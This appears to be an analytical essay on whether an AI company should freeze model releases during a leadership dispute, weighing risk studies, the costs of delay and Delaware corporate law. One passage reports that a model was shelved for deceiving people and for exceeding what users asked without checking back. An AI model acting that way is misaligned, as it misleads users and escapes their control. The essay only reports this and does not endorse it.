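These studies examined what happened after a purchase, a sale or an appointment, when there was usually a recognised owner or chief executive, so none of them measured a dispute. Kannan and colleagues left out the year of the purchase, so their data can't show whether patients were in more danger during the handover. The harm they measured built up over as much as three years of new budgets and staffing. A leadership dispute might last a week, which is too short to cause most of those changes, but it could create confusion about who is in charge, which these studies wouldn't have measured.

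Hospitals are also a poor comparison for a frontier model launch. They treat thousands of patients in similar ways, so a small cut in nursing hours can produce a measurable rise in patient falls. An AI company launches a frontier model only occasionally, and one bad decision can affect millions of users at once. There is no established rate of serious failures per launch against which to measure an increase.

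Reactors are a closer match for AI models in one respect, because the worst accident matters far more than the average one. Hausman acknowledged that nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, so she relied on smaller incidents that probably correlate with it. But the financial incentives differ, because a reactor's owner loses money when an unsafe plant shuts down, while an AI company loses money when it holds back a new model. No American regulator can stop a model launch the way the nuclear regulator can close a plant.

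If a dispute lasts long enough for the company to lose safety staff, the studies suggest that routine failures could plausibly rise by up to about a quarter, though a fall of about 15% is also within the range they found. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 out of 100 fully tested launches led to a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw the model. An increase of a quarter would raise that to 5. Any effect on a launch that was fully tested before a five-day dispute is probably smaller, provided the people who monitor the model are still at work.

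That estimate does not cover catastrophic misuse, which none of the studies could measure, or a model whose tests are unfinished. A claimant who skipped the last two weeks of testing for dangerous capabilities could easily raise the risk by more than a quarter. But skipping those tests would be just as dangerous under an undisputed chief executive.

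## What does a freeze cost, and how could it be abused?

Even a slight increase in risk would justify a freeze if waiting had no downsides. But a company that holds back a finished model loses sales, its customers go without the model, and the freeze gives anyone who wants the launch stopped a reason to prolong the dispute. The most recent evidence on the downsides of waiting comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their models.

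### What the delays of 2026 cost

In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

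Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints his explanation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median setback of two to three days from the group's model, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The estimated setback is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

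Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a real loss that the length of the delay doesn't reflect.

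This was not a delayed release, though, because in November Anthropic had not begun to train the model and no customer was waiting for it. The company's separate pause on general releases of new frontier models is a closer comparison, but it is too recent for its drawbacks to be clear.

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so they waited at most two months for an improved model.

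Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that OpenAI's August pause had also slowed GPT-6 Astra, though the company said it would eventually release the model. The model was out by September 11, five weeks after the company's first warning about it. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers to keep enough computing capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI may have lost some customers because of the slowdown, but it clearly had more than it could serve.

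Companies with settled leadership chose all of these delays. They could pick a time when waiting would do them little harm, explain the reason to customers, and resume once they were satisfied. During a dispute freeze, nobody could promise customers a date, because the end would depend on rivals for control or a court. A week of such a freeze would therefore probably do more harm than a week of the 2026 delays. It might also achieve less, because it could hold back a model that had passed every test, whereas OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model it considered deceptive away from the public.

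### Users and rivals

The simplest objection to a freeze is that people would go without something useful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and making new businesses possible. If a new model would help a laboratory choose which compounds to test, a month's freeze could delay that work by a month.

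The laboratory would usually lose less than that, because it could keep using the previous model. Users would lose only the new model's improvements over the old one, for as long as the freeze lasted. They could switch to another company's model if it was better, as some of OpenAI's customers considered doing in November 2023. The loss would be greatest when the new model could do something that no available model could, but the risks of such a model are also the least known.

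A freeze would be worse for the company, because customers who switched to a rival might not come back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to the others. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, likewise says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. A company that froze releases during a dispute would be slowing down alone, since its rivals would have no dispute of their own.

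If a company leads its closest competitor by three months, a four-week freeze would use up nearly a third of that lead in the market. The technical lead would shrink by less, because researchers would keep working on the next model. That continued research helps less the longer a freeze lasts. A model held back for six months may be worse than competitors' models by the time it comes out, in which case the company would get almost nothing for the money it spent on training.

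Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). A freeze during a dispute could also support that confidence if the public believed the company was waiting for a legitimate decision-maker, but customers might just as easily conclude that the company couldn't govern itself.

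### Staff who might leave

A forum post written after Altman's removal in 2023, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argues that pausing could drive away the people a lab most needs. Researchers who build the most capable models tend to have high status and long-standing connections inside the company, so they can organise resistance. If they leave for a competitor that hasn't paused, their knowledge speeds up its work. A lab that expects this has a strong reason never to pause.

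The post recommends warning employees early, keeping an up-to-date plan for what each would do during a pause, and offering paid leave to any who are unhappy. A commenter added that companies should pay staff mainly in money, because shares in a company's future profits would lose much of their value if it stopped capabilities work.

These arguments are about pausing development. A freeze on releases would leave most researchers' work unchanged and mainly affect the people who prepare, sell and support new products. Still, engineers who had spent a year on a model might resent seeing it held back over a fight between directors, especially if their bonuses depended on the launch.

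A lab that refuses to pause can also lose staff. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused, according to Axios. Amodei believes that responsible practices help with recruitment. When people join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them.

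Both men were defending safety measures, which employees can be proud of, but a freeze caused by a boardroom fight is unlikely to attract anyone. Still, the dispute itself would probably drive away far more people than a short freeze. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave because the board had removed Altman, and they would have done so whether or not the voice release went ahead.

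### Security fixes and tools for defenders

A freeze can easily avoid delaying security fixes if it exempts fixes and rollbacks, as Twitter's April 2022 lock exempted urgent changes. Someone would have to check that each exempted update was really a fix or rollback, because a claimant could hide a new capability in an update labeled as maintenance.

The harm from a freeze is harder to avoid when the new model is itself a security tool. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. A freeze of several weeks would use up part of it.

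OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A hospital's security team could use the model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network, and so could a criminal planning an attack. Delaying the release would hurt the hospital only if an attacker could get a similar model elsewhere in the meantime.

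OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners before the general public. If a company had given a model to hospitals and power companies before the dispute, those partners could keep using it during a freeze on wider access. This would preserve much of the benefit for defenders. Adding new partners would be harder, because someone would have to decide which ones to trust while control of the company was disputed.

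### The model stays at work inside the company

A release freeze would keep a model from the public while the company kept using it. The consequences could be large, because AI now does much of the labs' own research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even at the lower end, a company whose releases stayed frozen for six months would end the dispute with much stronger models than the public had seen.

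Freezing internal use of the new model wouldn't stop this either. Amodei has proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker. These estimates assume that the wait applies repeatedly to new models, so a freeze during a single dispute would cause a far shorter delay.

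During a dispute freeze, people outside the company would know less about its strongest model just when its leadership was least stable. Customers and independent researchers find problems that a company's own testers miss, but they can't examine a model before it's released. This is a better objection to a freeze than its failure to slow AI research, since it isn't meant to do that.

Outside testing, which a freeze would still allow, can make up for some of this. The company's own checks could continue too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring, and protection against misuse by the public comes later. A freeze on public release need not interrupt the internal stage. But a rule about releases couldn't stop a claimant from ordering more risky internal work during the freeze.

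### Starting a dispute to stop a launch

Nobody has had much opportunity to abuse a freeze, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a rule for one. If a company adopted such a rule, an opponent could stop a launch by starting a dispute, even without winning it.

A competitor could trigger a freeze with a takeover bid. Musk, who had his own AI company, xAI, made an offer for OpenAI in February 2025, 17 days before the release of GPT-4.5. There is no evidence that he did so to delay the launch. But suppose OpenAI's rules had frozen releases during any contested bid. If the freeze ended when the board rejected the offer, it would have lasted four days and GPT-4.5 would have come out on time. If it lasted until the bidder gave up, Musk could have delayed the model for as long as he kept his bid open.

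A lawsuit would be a cheaper way to do the same thing. Someone with a weak claim could offer to drop it for money, and the company might pay because every week in court would delay its releases. A freeze during Musk's suit against OpenAI would have lasted 21 months before the verdict, long enough to make almost any settlement attractive. An investor could also bet against a listed company's shares and then sue, expecting news of a freeze to push the price down.

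Directors could use a freeze to reverse a vote they had lost. For example, a board might vote six to one to go ahead with a launch, and the dissenting director might then claim that the approval is invalid because the board appointed the interim chief executive at an improperly called meeting. The claim might be sincere and even correct. But if making it is enough to stop the launch, one director has gained a veto that the company's rules never gave them.

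Limiting a freeze to rival claims to an office would prevent most abuse by bidders and litigants, because they don't normally claim to be chief executive. It wouldn't stop a dissenting director, who could support a removed executive's claim. This limit would provide very little protection if a letter from that executive's lawyer were enough to start a freeze.

Chief executives could also use the threat of a freeze to keep their jobs. In the example of the Tuesday launch, a board that wanted to remove the chief executive on Friday would know that the executive could stop the release by contesting the decision. Directors might then delay a justified removal until after the launch, or abandon it.

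An incumbent who wants the launch to go ahead may instead be tempted to deny that there is any dispute. Like Allen Wu at Arm China, a dismissed chief executive of an AI company could stay in the job, tell staff that the board's vote had no legal effect, and order the release. If only the chief executive could declare a dispute, the freeze would never start.

People can also honestly deny that there is a dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board could correctly have said that nobody else claimed to be chief executive. But the engineer who has to start the launch would struggle to tell an honest denial from a dishonest one, so someone with no stake in the result would have to decide quickly whether a claim was serious enough to justify a freeze. An unnecessary freeze would delay the company by some weeks, but wrongly rejecting a claim could let a leader without valid authority publish a model's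 weights, which no later court ruling could undo.

### When would a freeze pay?

A simple calculation can compare these costs with the harm a freeze might prevent. It covers one pending release and uses five quantities:

- q is the chance that the dispute causes a harmful release that settled leaders would have stopped.
- H is the harm such a release would do.
- c is the cost of each week of delay, to users and the company together.
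- T is the length of the freeze in weeks.
- a is the cost of abuse.

The expected harm that the freeze prevents is q times H. Its cost is c times T, plus a. The freeze is therefore worthwhile if

qH > cT + a

Suppose q is 0.005, or one chance in 200, H is 10,000, and c and a are both 10. These numbers are invented, but the units could be millions of dollars. The expected harm is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. Subtracting the cost of abuse leaves 40, which equals the cost of four weeks of delay at 10 a week. A three-week freeze would have a net benefit, a four-week freeze would break even, and a five-week freeze would do more harm than good.

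The cost of abuse, a, could reach 10 if somebody started one false dispute for every two genuine ones, and each false dispute froze a release for two weeks. Each of those freezes would cost 20, or 10 per genuine dispute. If there were one false dispute for every genuine one, and each false dispute froze a release for four weeks, a would rise to 40.

| What changes | Expected harm (qH) | Cost of abuse (a) | Break-even length |
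|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10 | 4 weeks |
| q is halved, to 0.0025 | 25 | 10 | 1.5 weeks |
| q falls to 0.001 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Weights are open, and H doubles to 20,000 | 100 | 10 | 9 weeks |
| Weights are open, but q is halved | 50 | 10 | 4 weeks |
| False disputes are more common and last longer | 50 | 40 | 1 week |

Open weights raise H because the developer can't withdraw the model after discovering the harm. In the table, doubling H more than doubles the time a freeze is worth, from four weeks to nine, because the loss from abuse stays the same. Open weights could multiply H by much more than two for a model that can help build a weapon, or barely raise it for a modest model similar to ones people can already download.

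Halving q shortens the break-even length from four weeks to a week and a half, and q is the number people know least about because the evidence on it is only indirect. The cost of delay is at least partly visible in a company's sales, and people can argue about H by studying what a model can do.

The value of q would be 0.005 if, for example, a company with settled leaders made a seriously harmful release 2 times in 100 and a dispute raised that by a quarter, to 2.5 in 100. That increase is near the top of the range in the studies of businesses that changed owners. If the dispute raised the risk by only a tenth, q would be 0.002, and the freeze would break even after one week.

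With the starting numbers, a freeze of either five or twelve days during OpenAI's 2023 crisis would have been worthwhile if the company had been about to release a new frontier model. The voice feature would have had a far smaller H. A freeze lasting the three months that Stability AI spent under interim leaders would need a q of 1.4% to break even. One lasting nearly two years, like the dispute at Arm China, would need about 10%, and it is hard to believe that a leadership dispute alone would make one release in ten seriously harmful.

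The calculation overstates the benefit of a freeze in one way, because it assumes that a freeze always prevents the harmful release. If the winner of the dispute approved the model without reviewing it again, the company would have paid for the delay and prevented nothing. If a freeze worked only half the time, its value would fall as much as if q were halved, so it would break even at a week and a half.

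The answer also depends on who does the calculation. A company bears most of the losses from delay, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. If the company counted only half of H, it would also end the freeze after a week and a half, even though a four-week freeze would break even for everyone combined. Company leaders deciding during a dispute would therefore tend to end a freeze too early.

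Nobody knows T when a dispute starts, so the company would have to repeat the calculation during the freeze. Weeks already lost don't count, because ending the freeze won't bring them back. Suppose four weeks have passed and a judge will decide on Friday who is chief executive. One more week costs 10 and could prevent an expected harm of 50, so the company should wait. If the court hasn't set a date and the lawyers expect the case to take six more months, waiting would cost about 260 to prevent the same 50.

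## Who may lawfully act for a company while its leadership is disputed?

OpenAI and Anthropic are organized under Delaware law, so a dispute over a leader's removal at either company would probably go to the state's Court of Chancery, where judges decide business disputes without a jury. A judge there can rule on who validly holds an office and can limit what the company does before the ruling. If a model launch were days away, those temporary limits would matter more than the ruling, which would probably come weeks or months later.

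### How a judge decides who holds office

Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets the court decide whether the election, appointment, removal or resignation of a director or officer was valid. If two people claim the same office, the judge can decide which of them is entitled to it, under the text that Counsel Stack publishes. A case runs roughly like this:

1. A stockholder, a director, or an officer whose own title is contested files the case. Engineers, customers and regulators have no right to file one.
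2. The company's registered agent, which receives legal papers for it, forwards them to everyone who claims the office.
3. The rivals agree on limits to what the company may do during the case, or the judge sets them. Lawyers call this a status quo order.
4. Each side gathers evidence for a trial. The judge can force the company to produce relevant records.
5. The judge rules on each disputed office, and can order a new election if the last one was invalid.
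6. The loser can appeal, and can ask the judge to keep the limits in place until the appeal ends.

McNally (2017) explains in *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case* that a Section 225 case can go to trial within 90 days, or sooner if it is urgent. The case moves fast because it is narrow. According to Fox Rothschild's *Disputes Over Board Composition or Officer Position*, the judge considers claims about directors' duties or share ownership only if they determine who holds office. A judge would therefore not normally ask whether a model is safe to release. Even so, 90 days is more than three times the four weeks at which a freeze broke even in the earlier calculation.

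At an AI company, a removed chief executive or any director could file under section 225, as could the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as stockholders. The court has also decided who sat on a nonprofit's board, in *Hockessin Cmty. Ctr., Inc. v. Swift* (Justia), so a split among the Foundation's own directors could go to the same court. A dispute over who sits on Anthropic's trust fits section 225 less well, because trustees are not the company's directors or officers. The judge might still have to settle it to decide whether the trust's votes for directors counted.

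Eldon Klaassen's removal from Allegro, a maker of energy-trading software, was much like the Friday removal in the earlier example. Klaassen was Allegro's founder and chief executive. On November 1, 2012, the other four directors dismissed him at the end of a regular board meeting and made one of themselves, Raymond Hood, interim chief executive. According to the Delaware Supreme Court in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014), they gave him no warning because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees.

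Seven months later Klaassen declared that he was still chief executive, tried to dismiss Hood, and sued. The trial judge ruled against him about four months after he filed, and the Supreme Court upheld the result five months later. It held that the directors did not have to warn him before a regular meeting. Their alleged deception could at most make the removal "voidable", meaning it stood unless a court set it aside. Klaassen had lost the right to ask for that by going along with his removal. He had offered to help Hood learn the business, negotiated a consulting job, and commented on Hood's employment agreement.

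A removed chief executive who wants to preserve a claim therefore has good reason to object quickly, perhaps before Tuesday's launch. Even an executive who wants the launch to go ahead may have to start a dispute that puts it in doubt.

An executive who wins on procedure may not gain much time. In October 2025 a judge found that Caribevision TV Network's new managers had validly taken office but had removed its chief executive, Carlos Vasallo, at a meeting without proper notice. The managers called another meeting for November 5 to ratify the removal, and the judge refused to stop it (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Ramon Diez Barroso et al. v. Vasallo TV Group LLC et al*, 2025). Vasallo's win gained him less than four weeks before the next vote. Caribevision is a limited liability company, governed by its own statute and contract, but a corporation's board could also redo a defective vote properly.

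Sam Altman might have raised a similar point in 2023. Greg Brockman, who chaired OpenAI's board, was not part of the meeting that removed Altman, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). If OpenAI's bylaws required notice to every director and Brockman received none, a court might have found the removal invalid. The four directors who wanted Altman out could then have given notice and voted again.

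### What the company can do in the meantime

Courts customarily issue status quo orders in section 225 cases. These orders usually bar the directors in control from making deals outside the ordinary course of business (what the company does routinely) until the court resolves the dispute, according to a 1994 ruling quoted in a 2025 court filing on Docket Alarm. A party who ignores the order risks being held in contempt of court.

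One such order restricted CCSB Financial, the owner of a bank, during a fight over its board. Among other acts, it prohibited contracts "other than those required in the ordinary course of business operations". It also prohibited contracts that were required in the ordinary course if they would "effect a significant change in the business operation" of the company or its subsidiaries. If a party objected to a prohibited act during a notice period, the company could go ahead only with the unanimous approval of its directors or the court's permission.

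The directors in control then replaced the company's lawyer and tried to put new people on the bank's board. In *Park G.P., Inc. et al. v. CCSB Financial Corp* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the change of lawyer but blocked the changes to the bank's board. The objecting side had conceded that hiring a lawyer was ordinary, so it could not use the order to challenge the board's choice. Replacing a majority of the bank's directors was a significant change, and nobody had shown that ordinary business required it.

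At an AI company, the second ruling would help a rival who objected to replacing the people who approve releases. For example, a claimant who installed a new Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic would change who could stop the launch, although replacing one officer is a smaller change than replacing most of a board.

The judge ruled on the CCSB objections 41 days after the company made them. A court can move faster in an emergency, but a company that had to wait that long for every disputed launch would in effect be under a freeze. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Provides Guidelines On Standstill Orders* describes a less restrictive arrangement from 2013. Unless there are special circumstances, a standstill order should let a company take extraordinary action after giving the other side seven days' notice, so that the other side has time to ask the court to intervene.

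Under a seven-day rule, notice given on Friday would delay the Tuesday launch until at least the following Friday. But section 225 alone would not stop the launch, because someone must ask the court for an order. To stop Tuesday's launch, a claimant would have to file over the weekend and seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days and sometimes within hours.

A judge can also decide provisionally who is in charge. Early in the Caribevision case, the court named Vasallo "status quo CEO", although his right to the job was in dispute. With such a designation, engineers at an AI company would know whose orders to follow during the case. But it would not mean the provisional chief executive was likely to win, so the judge would still need to limit what that person could release.

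Those limits may end before the appeal does. In Klaassen's case the judge kept most of them, partly because Klaassen risked irreparable harm if the board took steps that couldn't be reversed. The board could prepare a budget for 2014, but no category could grow by a larger percentage than the company had grown in 2013. It could also hire and dismiss staff two ranks below the executives, according to Morris James, a Delaware law firm. Klaassen had to post a $1 million bond. But in the Caribevision case the order ended with the final judgment, and the judge refused to impose new limits.

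If a court let the limits lapse in the same way at an AI company, the winner of the trial could publish a model's weights the next morning, and a successful appeal months later would come too late to prevent it. The same court acknowledged in *Isaac Soleimani v. Andre Hakkak* (2024) that a manager who acts outside the ordinary course and is later found not to hold the post could do irreparable harm. A new lawsuit can also follow the first. In July 2014, the fight over Westech Capital was already in its second section 225 case while appeals from the first were still pending, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Salamone v. Gorman*.

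### When the person who approved a launch had no right to

If an interim chief executive approves the launch and a judge rules three months later that the board never validly removed the old one, the interim's acts don't automatically lose their effect. If the removal was only voidable, it was valid until the judge set it aside. But the trial judge in Klaassen's case thought that breaking a notice rule in a statute, charter or bylaw made everything done at the meeting void, as though it had never happened. An engineer reading the board's minutes could not reliably tell which kind of defect the removal had.

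Delaware law also protects outsiders who relied on someone who did not validly hold office. *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2012) quotes a definition of a de facto director as someone "in possession of and exercising the powers of that office" after an apparent election that proves defective. That person's acts can bind the company in its dealings with third parties. Delaware courts have applied the same idea to officers.

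In a December 2020 ruling on Stream TV Networks, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered an agreement that two outside directors had approved in May. The brothers who controlled the company had appointed those directors, then argued that the appointments were invalid. The judge thought the appointments were valid, and that the agreement would bind the company even if they weren't, because the brothers had told investors and employees that the two were directors and had included them in eight board meetings. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the judge's reading of a separate rule on stockholder votes, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Explains Proper Methods to Expand Board Seats* (2020).

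By the same reasoning, a customer who bought access to a new model could probably hold the company to the contract even if the person who approved the launch was not validly chief executive. This protection is weaker for a large partner that knew about the dispute, because it would find it harder to claim it was misled. The protection is also uncertain when two people act as chief executive at once. A court would look at who actually exercised the powers of the office, which favours whoever controls the staff and systems, as Allen Wu did at Arm China.

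A claimant may therefore try to seize the company's assets early. After rejecting the agreement, the Stream TV brothers tried to remove prototype technology from a storage facility in the Netherlands. One of them also set up a new company and purported to grant it a licence to Stream's technology. At an AI company, the equivalent would be copying the model weights to a server the other side couldn't reach.

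George Farley was the last director left on the three-seat board of Applied Energetics, a defence technology company. In 2016, with no other director to object, he issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held both acts invalid in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020). A three-seat board needed two directors for a quorum, and Farley could not avoid that requirement by signing a written consent alone. Until another director joined, he could only fill the vacancies. Two law firms had worked on the share issue, and neither had questioned his authority.

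An AI company's board could end up in the same position if directors resigned in protest. If the board had seven seats and the standard quorum of four, three remaining directors could not approve a release or confirm an interim chief executive until they appointed at least one more director. The company's bylaws could set a lower quorum, but never below a third of the seats.

The judge also held that the court had the power to validate Farley's acts. Since 2014, Delaware law has allowed a board to ratify a defective act by following set procedures, or the court to validate it. The company must have had the power to do the act, and somebody must have tried to do it at the time, so a company can't invent or backdate a decision. Applied Energetics had the power to issue shares and pay its officers, so only the authorisation was missing. The judge postponed deciding whether the court should use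 its power until after a trial.

A board that won a dispute could probably use these rules to ratify a launch the wrong person had approved. Ratification would fix defects in contracts and internal approvals, but it couldn't replace the risk assessment that the rightful decision-maker should have made. If the board refused to ratify the launch, it could withdraw a hosted model but not open weights. The court in Farley's case could bar him from transferring the disputed shares during the lawsuit, but it has no comparable power over anonymous downloaders.

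### When nobody can outvote anybody

Sometimes everyone agrees who the directors are, but the board is evenly split. In that case, Section 226 of the corporation law lets the court appoint a custodian, an outsider who keeps the business going, if it finds that the deadlock threatens the company with irreparable harm and that the stockholders can't end it.

The best-known example is TransPerfect, a translation company. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were its only directors. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the other half. In 2015 the Court of Chancery found the directors hopelessly deadlocked and appointed a lawyer, Robert Pincus, as custodian to sell the company, even though it was profitable. Pincus could also vote as a third director when the two disagreed on something important. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017, and Shawe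 bought Elting's half the following year.

A custodian with those powers could break a tie over a model launch. But a custodian who was a lawyer new to the company would have to rely on its staff to judge the test results, and those staff might be on opposite sides of the dispute. The court might also need to issue a status quo order before it could appoint anyone. *Chancery Decides Contours of Status Quo Order in Proceeding to Break Deadlock* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2013) describes a case in which it did so for two directors who each owned half of a company.

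OpenAI's company board is unlikely to need a custodian, because the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. An even split inside the Foundation would be harder to resolve. Anthropic's trust could break most deadlocks at the next election of directors, if its trustees agreed.

### What a succession plan leaves open

Many companies have an emergency succession plan in case the chief executive dies, falls seriously ill or leaves without warning. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to address emergency succession in their governance guidelines. A typical plan names an interim chief executive and one or two alternates. It also covers who calls the board together, who informs employees and investors, and how long the interim may serve. A thorough plan also covers access to bank accounts and computer systems.

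After a sudden death, such a plan would settle who decides whether the Tuesday launch goes ahead. A lab could also specify whether the interim leader takes over all the chief executive's powers under its frontier safety framework, which a general plan could easily omit.

A succession plan takes effect when an office is vacant, so a removed executive who contests the dismissal can accept the plan but deny that it applies. The removed executive may also have approved the plan and chosen the interim replacement, possibly a close ally. Even an interim the board chooses may side with the removed executive, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI.

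Delaware's rules for emergency bylaws let directors act without the usual quorum during emergencies such as an attack, a disaster or an epidemic, but they don't cover a leadership dispute. Allegro's directors asked senior officers to secure the company's assets before telling Klaassen that they were removing him. This couldn't prove the removal was valid, but it made it much harder for him to act as chief executive in the meantime.

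### Promises to a buyer

While a sale is pending, a board may not be free to use all of its authority, because merger agreements commonly require the seller to run the business in the ordinary course until the deal closes. *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* shows how literally Delaware courts can read that promise. MAPS had agreed to buy fifteen hotels for $5.8 billion. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the seller closed some hotels, ran others without their normal amenities, and laid off or furloughed more than 5,000 employees, according to Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That Seller's Change of Business Operations* (2022).

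The seller had not obtained the buyer's consent. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2020 that MAPS could withdraw from the deal, and the Supreme Court agreed in December 2021. The contract required the seller to act consistently with its own past practice, so the court compared the changes with how the seller had run those hotels before, which Hogan Lovells' *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* calls its "operational history". The seller's measures failed this test even though they were reasonable and common in the industry, as Farrell Fritz's *Course Correction* notes.

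Under this ruling, a lab that shipped a model every month could break a similar promise by freezing releases, as the hotel owner did by shutting things down. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that holding models back for safety reasons is now part of their past practice, since both did so in 2026, but neither did so because of a leadership dispute. A lab planning to sell itself would be safer if the merger agreement expressly allowed a freeze or the buyer consented first.

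When Elon Musk tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter, he claimed that the company had broken its promise to operate in the ordinary course of business by dismissing two senior executives and slowing hiring. Twitter disagreed, and no court ruled on the point.

In a large deal, American antitrust law bars the buyer from taking control of the business, including its product launches, before a mandatory waiting period ends. This is separate from any rule that requires regulators to consent to a new owner. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because two of them had taken control of parts of the third's business too early. Among other things, the buyers had halted its drilling of new wells. A buyer that demanded a veto over every routine model launch at an AI company could face a similar penalty. Merger agreements normally let the buyer refuse exceptional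 acts, so both sides need to know whether a launch counts as exceptional.

Rule 21 of the UK Takeover Code restricts a target company's board even if the board has promised the bidder nothing. Once a genuine offer has arrived or seems imminent, the directors generally need shareholders' approval for anything that might frustrate it, and for material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. For example, if a bidder wanted an AI company mainly for its unreleased model, the board would need that approval before publishing the weights to make the company less valuable to the bidder. The Code covers mainly British public companies, so it would not apply to a bid for OpenAI or Anthropic.

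### Is a frontier release ordinary?

Status quo orders and merger agreements both rely on the idea of the ordinary course of business. No court is known to have applied it to the release of an AI model, and both sides would have good arguments about whether a release qualifies.

A lawyer who wanted the launch to proceed would first argue that OpenAI had already released two Astra models in 2026, so another in the new year would fit the pattern. Staff would run the usual tests, the usual people would approve the release, and existing customers would buy it. The lawyer could also cite the CCSB ruling to argue that if the other side had conceded that launching models was ordinary, it couldn't use the order to claim that the company should have launched a different one. The lawyer could add that AI models are supposed to improve, so greater capability alone doesn't make a launch exceptional.

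The opposing lawyer would define the act more narrowly, as a first release at a new risk level, which the company has never done before. OpenAI had to specify new safeguards for Astra at the "Critical" threshold, which is hard to call routine. Even if a launch were ordinary business, an order like CCSB's would also exclude contracts that significantly changed the business.

Releasing open weights is even harder to defend as ordinary at a company that usually sells access to hosted models, because it would permanently give away something customers would otherwise pay for. But the test depends on each company's own past practice. A lab that had always kept its weights private could not plausibly call an open release routine, but Nvidia could, because it regularly publishes open models.

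The result would depend largely on whether the judge saw the act as "launching a model" or as "launching the first model at this level of risk". Under a status quo order, the judge should favor the narrower description, because the order is meant to keep one claimant from doing things the other couldn't undo. The judge would probably allow a monthly update to a hosted model, but probably not the first "Critical" model, and almost certainly not the release of open weights by a company that had never released any.

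The answer is less predictable under a merger agreement, which protects the buyer's interest in the business it agreed to buy. A buyer might welcome the on-time launch of a powerful hosted model, even one that posed a new level of risk, but would have good reason to object if the seller gave the weights away.

The quoted part of the CCSB order restricted contracts. A judge who copied that wording for an AI company could leave a dangerous release outside the order, because loosening a filter on an existing model might not require a new contract. A claimant worried about such a release could ask the judge to explicitly cover model releases, open weights and changes to safeguards, and to require seven days' notice of each.

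## When does a change of control require notice or consent?

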